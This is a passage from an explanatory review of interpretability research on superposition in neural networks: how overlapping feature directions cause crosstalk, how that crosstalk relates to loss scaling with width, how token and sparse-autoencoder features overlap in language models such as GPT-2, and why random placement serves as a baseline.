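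When features are equally common and an average of one is active per input, 37 per cent of inputs have no active features and another 37 per cent have exactly one, so there is usually no sum that could become Gaussian. At α = 1, the power of 1/m also stayed the same when the average number of active features rose from 1 to about 7.5.

Random and optimal placements both have a mean squared overlap close to 1/m, so the 1/m law can't be used to tell them apart. Training can change only the constant in front of 1/m. Liu and colleagues argue that it does so mainly by reducing the largest overlaps, because these determine how negative the bias has to be.

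When few features are active, reducing the largest overlap allows a lower cutoff. Among 1000 random directions in 100 dimensions, the largest overlap is typically about 0.46. Removing all crosstalk from a single active feature with a value of up to 2 would then require a cutoff of about 0.92, which would also erase many real signals. If all overlaps were at the Welch bound of 0.095, a cutoff of 0.19 would be enough.

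To test for such an arrangement, they measured how much the squared overlaps varied. The variance is zero in an equiangular tight frame and close to 2/m² for random directions. In the trained networks, column lengths formed two groups, one slightly above 1 and one slightly below, and more common features were more likely to be in the longer group. Among the longer columns, the variance was mostly smaller than for random directions, and it came close to zero when features were about equally common.

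The number of longer columns was around m²/2, close to the maximum for an equiangular tight frame. The longer columns only resemble such a frame, because an exact one of that maximum size is impossible at most widths. By the same whole-number argument as before, for any m above 3 it would require m + 2 to be a perfect square, which rules out widths of 10 and 100.

The favoured features are also a selected group, and the mean squared overlap among the shorter columns was above 1/m. In some networks it was close to 1 and hardly fell as width increased. Training had kept the overlaps among the favoured features small and uniform by crowding the other features together.

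Unequal frequencies make this crowding worthwhile. For α above about 1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/m, with a power close to 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues explain this with a deliberately extreme picture in which the m²/2 most common features are stored well and contribute almost nothing to the loss. The remaining loss is then proportional to the total frequency of all the other features:

$$\sum_{i>m^2/2} i^{-\alpha} \;\propto\; \left(m^2\right)^{-(\alpha-1)} = m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$$

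They tested this explanation with networks of 50 to 150 dimensions, where m²/2 exceeds 1000 and every feature could be stored well. If the explanation were complete, the loss should have returned to falling as 1/m. For large α it still fell somewhat faster than that, though more slowly than the formula predicts. Their revised explanation is that overlaps shrink gradually with a feature's frequency instead of dividing features into two groups. They have no solution for the optimal directions in this case.

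Random directions cannot adapt in this way, because a common feature is as likely as a rare one to have large overlaps. Their crosstalk variance falls only as 1/m, however unequal the frequencies are. Going from 10 to 100 dimensions would divide this variance by 10, whereas the loss would be divided by 100 under the formula for trained networks at α = 2. The advantage of training would then grow with width instead of being limited to a fraction m/n. However, the most common feature accounts for 61 per cent of activity at α = 2, which means that much of this advantage comes from keeping crosstalk low for a handful of features.

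## Do language models place their features at random?

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers need a substitute to measure how the features overlap. Liu and colleagues used the model's vocabulary, which is known exactly. Others have used features that sparse autoencoders find, or small networks trained on real text.

### Tokens as features

A language model ends with an output matrix that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model scores each token by taking the inner product of its row with the final activation, then uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. The rows therefore serve as readout directions, and they far outnumber the dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 model has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, a load of 65.

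Liu and colleagues treat each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. They examined four families of open models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) and four sizes of GPT-2. No row had shrunk to zero, so the models had not dropped any tokens. After scaling the rows to length one, they computed the overlap of every pair. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, though they call the data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line.

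Tokens are a convenient but narrow choice. Only one token comes next, so the final activation need not be the sum of several token directions that the noise model assumes. The output matrix also gives no direct information about the more abstract features in earlier layers, such as one for French text.

The 1/m trend cannot show whether the placement is random. At GPT-2's load, a tight frame has a mean squared overlap only 1.5 per cent below the random value, and that difference is far too small to see in noisy data. But the trend constrains how many dimensions the tokens use. If the directions were spread evenly over only d of the m dimensions, their mean squared overlap would be about 1/d. A 1/m trend therefore suggests that the effective number of dimensions, d, grows in proportion to the width, m, although it may be much smaller.

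GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output, so Luisto's measurements of the embeddings also apply to the output. A mean overlap of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.054 give a mean squared overlap of about 0.076. This is 58 times the 1/768 expected from random placement, as if the tokens shared only 13 dimensions instead of 768.

Most of this excess arises because the features lean towards one common direction. This does little harm at the output, because softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a shift shared by all tokens cancels. The variance of the overlaps around their mean is a better measure of harmful crosstalk, and in GPT-2 it is about 2.2 times the value expected from random placement.

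### From overlap to loss

The usual training loss of a language model is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Liu and colleagues connect it to overlap with a simplified case. Write $a_j$ for the row of token j. Suppose that token i is correct and that the final activation has length one and points exactly along $a_i$. The score of token j is then $s_j = a_j \cdot a_i / \|a_i\|$, and the loss is

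$$\ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j\neq i} e^{s_j - s_i}\Bigr)$$

If the scores of the wrong tokens are small, $e^{s_j}$ is approximately $1 + s_j + s_j^2/2$. Liu and colleagues argue that the sum of the linear terms doesn't depend on the width because it reflects correlations in the language, such as the fact that both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like". The squared terms are proportional to the squared overlaps, so their part of the loss should fall as 1/m.

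The researchers checked that the average row length hardly changes with width. The calculation also assumes that the final activation has length one, but RMSNorm normalizes it to length √m. The typical score of a wrong token would then be $\sqrt m \cdot \|a_j\|/\sqrt m = \|a_j\|$, which doesn't shrink as the model gets wider. The 1/m prediction therefore holds only if a learned rescaling after the normalization cancels the factor of √m.

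To test the prediction, Liu and colleagues measured each model's loss on 10,000 passages from each of four text collections, and fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\gamma}} + L_0$$

Each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection had its own offset $L_0$, but all shared the same C and γ. The fitted exponent γ was 0.91 ± 0.04.

They also derived an exponent for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on model size and data. The loss of these models falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.35 ± 0.02, and the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52 ± 0.03, so the loss falls as the width to the power −0.88 ± 0.06.

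The toy model predicts an exponent near 1 when every feature is stored. If the models dropped rare tokens instead, the loss would depend on the total frequency of the dropped tokens. Token frequency falls with rank i as $i^{-\alpha}$, with α close to 1, so the predicted loss would fall as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$, which barely changes as m grows.

This comparison is evidence against models dropping tokens, but not against them dropping other kinds of features. If the relevant features had an α of about 1.9, a model could drop the rare ones, use no superposition and still have a loss exponent of 0.9.

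### Other explanations for the exponent

Wider models usually have more layers and more parameters too, so a trend in width could have its cause in any of these. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, try to separate the contributions with the formula

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{m} + \frac{B}{\ell} + \frac{D}{\tau^{1/3}}$$

where ℓ is the number of layers, τ measures training time, and A, B and D are coefficients. They attribute the width term to crosstalk and the depth term to layers that do similar work and average out one another's errors. Theory fixes the exponents, and only the coefficients and the constant $L_0$ are fitted to data.

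The formula agrees with the losses of the Pythia models, but Liu and Gore consider the evidence less conclusive for width and depth than for training time because the models cover a limited range of sizes. The Chinchilla losses support all the terms better once the least-trained runs are excluded. Both researchers also worked on the original study, so this follow-up is not an independent replication.

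Their formula also limits how much of the loss crosstalk could explain. In a model with the best ratio of width to depth, the width term makes up two thirds of the loss due to limited model size. If the amount of training data is also optimal for the available computing power, the width term makes up a third of the loss above $L_0$.

The depth term may also explain why the measured exponents are slightly below 1. The number of parameters is roughly 12m²ℓ, so if it grows as $m^{2.52}$, depth grows only as $m^{0.52}$. With a third of the size-related loss coming from depth, the combined exponent would be about 0.84, within the error of the Chinchilla estimate.

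But the two terms are hard to separate using the data, because developers tend to keep the ratio of width to depth within a narrow range. In one family, Farseer, the ratio is constant, so the width and depth coefficients cannot be determined separately, as Liu and Gore note.

Liu and Gore say the mainstream view is instead that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data, because models learn common features or skills before rare ones. On this view, the exponents should vary with the data instead of being fixed. Liu and colleagues also cite a model by Jinyeop Song and others that gives a loss proportional to 1/m without overlapping features. In that model, many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, which averages out as their number grows. Liu and colleagues think this applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling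 Laws* (2026) uses gradients to measure overlap in the responses of the whole network, instead of considering overlap between feature directions.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix but do not identify what makes the loss fall in the whole network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes with width or feature statistics. A direct experiment would keep width and depth fixed, force the token directions to overlap more, and compare the rise in loss with the prediction.

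### When crosstalk carries information

If features are placed independently at random, their overlaps don't depend on what they mean. The overlap between the "December" and "Christmas" features is as likely to be negative as positive, however often the two words occur together. Averaged over placements, crosstalk is therefore uncorrelated with the signal, even if the features are strongly correlated. Crosstalk can become useful only if training gives related features suitable overlaps.

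Prieto and colleagues studied this with real text and known features. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words, and made each word an on/off feature. Each input showed which of these words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained toy autoencoders on about 1.6 million such inputs.

The simplest case of helpful crosstalk is a linear autoencoder whose inputs vary along at most m independent patterns. It can then reproduce every input exactly, apart from a constant that the bias supplies. For a feature whose column in W has squared length $\|w_i\|^2$, the readout consists of $\|w_i\|^2 x_i$ plus crosstalk. Since the total must equal $x_i$,

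$$\text{crosstalk on feature } i = \left(1 - \|w_i\|^2\right) x_i$$

If the squared length is 0.2, the feature's own direction supplies a fifth of the correct reading and the related features supply the rest. Real text has more than m independent patterns, so some error remains. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove part of this error.

Weight decay favours this arrangement because it penalizes the total squared length of the columns. If the network has to filter out crosstalk as noise, every stored feature needs a column of length about 1, so the total for n features is about n. If it uses the correlations instead, W acts as a projection onto m patterns and the total is m. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the total falls from about 10,000 to 800.

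In trained networks with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters in a two-dimensional map of the feature directions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. The names of the months formed a circle in calendar order, matching how often they occur together in the text. A linear readout explained 98 per cent of the variance of the months, even though none of their directions was perpendicular to all the others.

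The reading of a word can depend heavily on context. When "Beatles" or a band member's surname was the only active feature, the network recovered almost nothing, but on real passages it explained more than half of each word's variance. Crosstalk improved the reading of "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the validation passages that contained the word.

A word's usual context can also occur without the word. Suppose five active features in the running example each overlap by 0.1 with an inactive one. Together they add 0.5 to its readout, four times the typical crosstalk under random placement. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, the negative bias suppresses many such false readings, but it also weakens the reading of a word in an unusual context. For example, "Christmas" on its own produces an output of only about 0.2 instead of 1.

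In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout explained at least half of the variance of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4073 less frequent words reached that level only with a nonlinear readout. Some of the least accurately stored words still appeared in sensible clusters, so a feature can have a meaningful position even if the network recovers it poorly.

Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles with a second text collection. They also found them in a two-layer transformer (the type of network used for language models) trained to report which words had already appeared in a passage. That task is much closer to keeping a word list than to predicting the next token. The results show that correlations in text can organize feature directions, but they don't show how much of a language model's crosstalk is helpful.

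Features that never occur together also depart from random placement, because their overlap never causes interference between two active features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a network on two groups of 100 features, with two features from a single group active on each input. Overlaps between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were strongly negative. A noise model that assumes features are active independently would include crosstalk from these overlaps on inputs that never occur.

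### Overlaps that two models share

If each model placed its features at random, independently of other models, the overlaps between features in one model would not help predict the overlaps in another. Gong and colleagues compared two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, using sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each. They judged how similar features were in meaning from short written descriptions.

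They found 459,229 feature pairs with an overlap above 0.4 but dissimilar descriptions, where a pair in one model also resembled a pair in the other.

These overlaps are too large for the autoencoders' directions to have been placed uniformly at random. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so an overlap of 0.4 between random directions would be nine standard deviations from zero. 32,768 random directions would form roughly 540 million pairs, and the chance that even one pair would overlap this much is less than one in a billion. But a sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several similar ones, so its directions may overlap more than the model's own features do.

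The number of shared pairs is harder to interpret because, with so many features, some pairs would match by chance, and one feature can appear in many pairs. Gong and colleagues therefore also tested whether the patterns carry over to larger models. They prefixed a prompt with text that strongly activates an interfering feature, then checked whether words of the target type rose into the 30 most likely next tokens.

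For place names in Llama-3.1-70B, this happened in 28.2 per cent of cases with text from strongly interfering features and in 24.5 per cent with random text. For numbers in Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 29.9 and 27.2 per cent. Science words in Gemma-2-9B showed no significant difference, and the transfer was unclear for several other types of feature. For numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, text from weakly interfering features worked slightly better than text from strongly interfering ones. The effect is real for some features, but it is small and uneven.

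Correlations in the training text could produce much of this agreement, since models trained on similar text encounter the same words together and may give them similar overlaps. Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for less obvious connections between the overlapping features, and at least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7 per cent of the pairs. In a stricter test, a language model compared a strongly overlapping pair with a weakly overlapping pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It judged the strongly overlapping pair to be more closely related 64.3 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance.

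One example links Beethoven with frustration, which the researchers tentatively trace to accounts of his deafness. Such a connection could be common in text without being apparent from short descriptions of the two features. The claim that superposition in language models "is NOT random" is therefore justified if "random" means independent of the data and of other models. Some of the crosstalk could still lack a pattern, since the shared pairs are a selected group with unusually large overlaps.

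### Spurious connections between layers

Overlap also affects attempts to trace a network's computation. Researchers measure how strongly one feature influences another in a later layer by combining the first feature's direction, the weights in between and the second feature's direction into a single number. If either layer stores its features in superposition, many of these numbers are nonzero even for unrelated features. Olah and colleagues call these spurious connections interference weights.

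The simplest example is the toy autoencoder, which is meant to copy each feature to the output, so its ideal table of connections is the identity matrix. The actual table is $W^\top W$, which for columns of length one is the Gram matrix. In the running example, it contains 4096 real connections of strength 1 and about 16.8 million spurious ones with a typical strength of 1/32. Each spurious connection is weak, but the sum of their squared strengths is four times that of the real connections.

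Real connections in a copying task are easy to recognize because they are all strong. In a network where real strengths vary, weak real connections would be hard to distinguish from spurious ones. Under random placement, the running example has about 11,000 spurious positive connections stronger than 0.1.

Olah and colleagues reproduced this problem with a harder toy task, in which 128 features in 16 dimensions had to influence one another through a table of connections, most of them zero. The strengths of the real and spurious connections overlapped, as they seem to in a one-layer language model the team had studied earlier. A cut-off based on strength would therefore discard some real connections or keep many spurious ones.

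A more principled test removes one connection at a time and measures how much the loss rises. This test would count a connection such as the one from "December" to "Christmas" as real if it improves the output, even though it comes from an overlap. But testing every pair of features separately would take far too much computation in a large model, which may have millions of features. Olah and colleagues compared measures that need less computation, such as a connection's average effect, but they ask readers to treat all their results as preliminary and with low confidence.

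The copying network was also trained twice with different random seeds, using 100 independent features in 20 dimensions. The real connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the strengths of the spurious ones in one network were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real connections agreed perfectly and the spurious ones became more structured, but the spurious ones still didn't match between the two networks.

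This is close to what random placement predicts, and it contrasts with the shared overlaps that Gong and colleagues report. The toy features are independent, so nothing in the data favours one overlap over another, and the seed determines which features overlap. Features in text are correlated, which favours some overlaps over others. The two results are compatible if these correlations determine part of a language model's overlaps and the random initialization determines much of the rest.

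### Random placement as a baseline

Even if no language model places its features at random, random directions are still useful for judging which measurements need an explanation. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues on sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score on such an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that training has found the right directions.

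Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues that in some random one-layer networks, a linear readout can already detect whether any given pair of features is active together. Finding such a readout in a trained network therefore doesn't show that training created it or that later layers use it.

Uniform random placement is often too easy to reject as a baseline for overlaps. GPT-2's token vectors lean towards one common direction, which is enough to rule it out. A stricter baseline would draw random directions with the same mean and eigenvalues as the measured ones. Any remaining excess of large overlaps would point to particular pairs or groups of features, such as the months.

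Training the same model with several seeds provides another baseline. After subtracting the mean, suppose each overlap consists of a part $s_{ij}$ that is the same for every seed and an unrelated part $r_{ij}$ that changes with the seed. The correlation between the overlaps in two such models is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

which is the fraction of the variance that does not depend on the seed. It would be zero for independent random placement. In GPT-2, the variance around the mean is 0.0029, compared with 0.0013 for random directions. If the seed-dependent part were as large as in a random placement and the rest were the same for every seed, the correlation would be about 0.55. A much lower value would mean that most of the excess also depends on the seed, so correlations in the text could not explain it.
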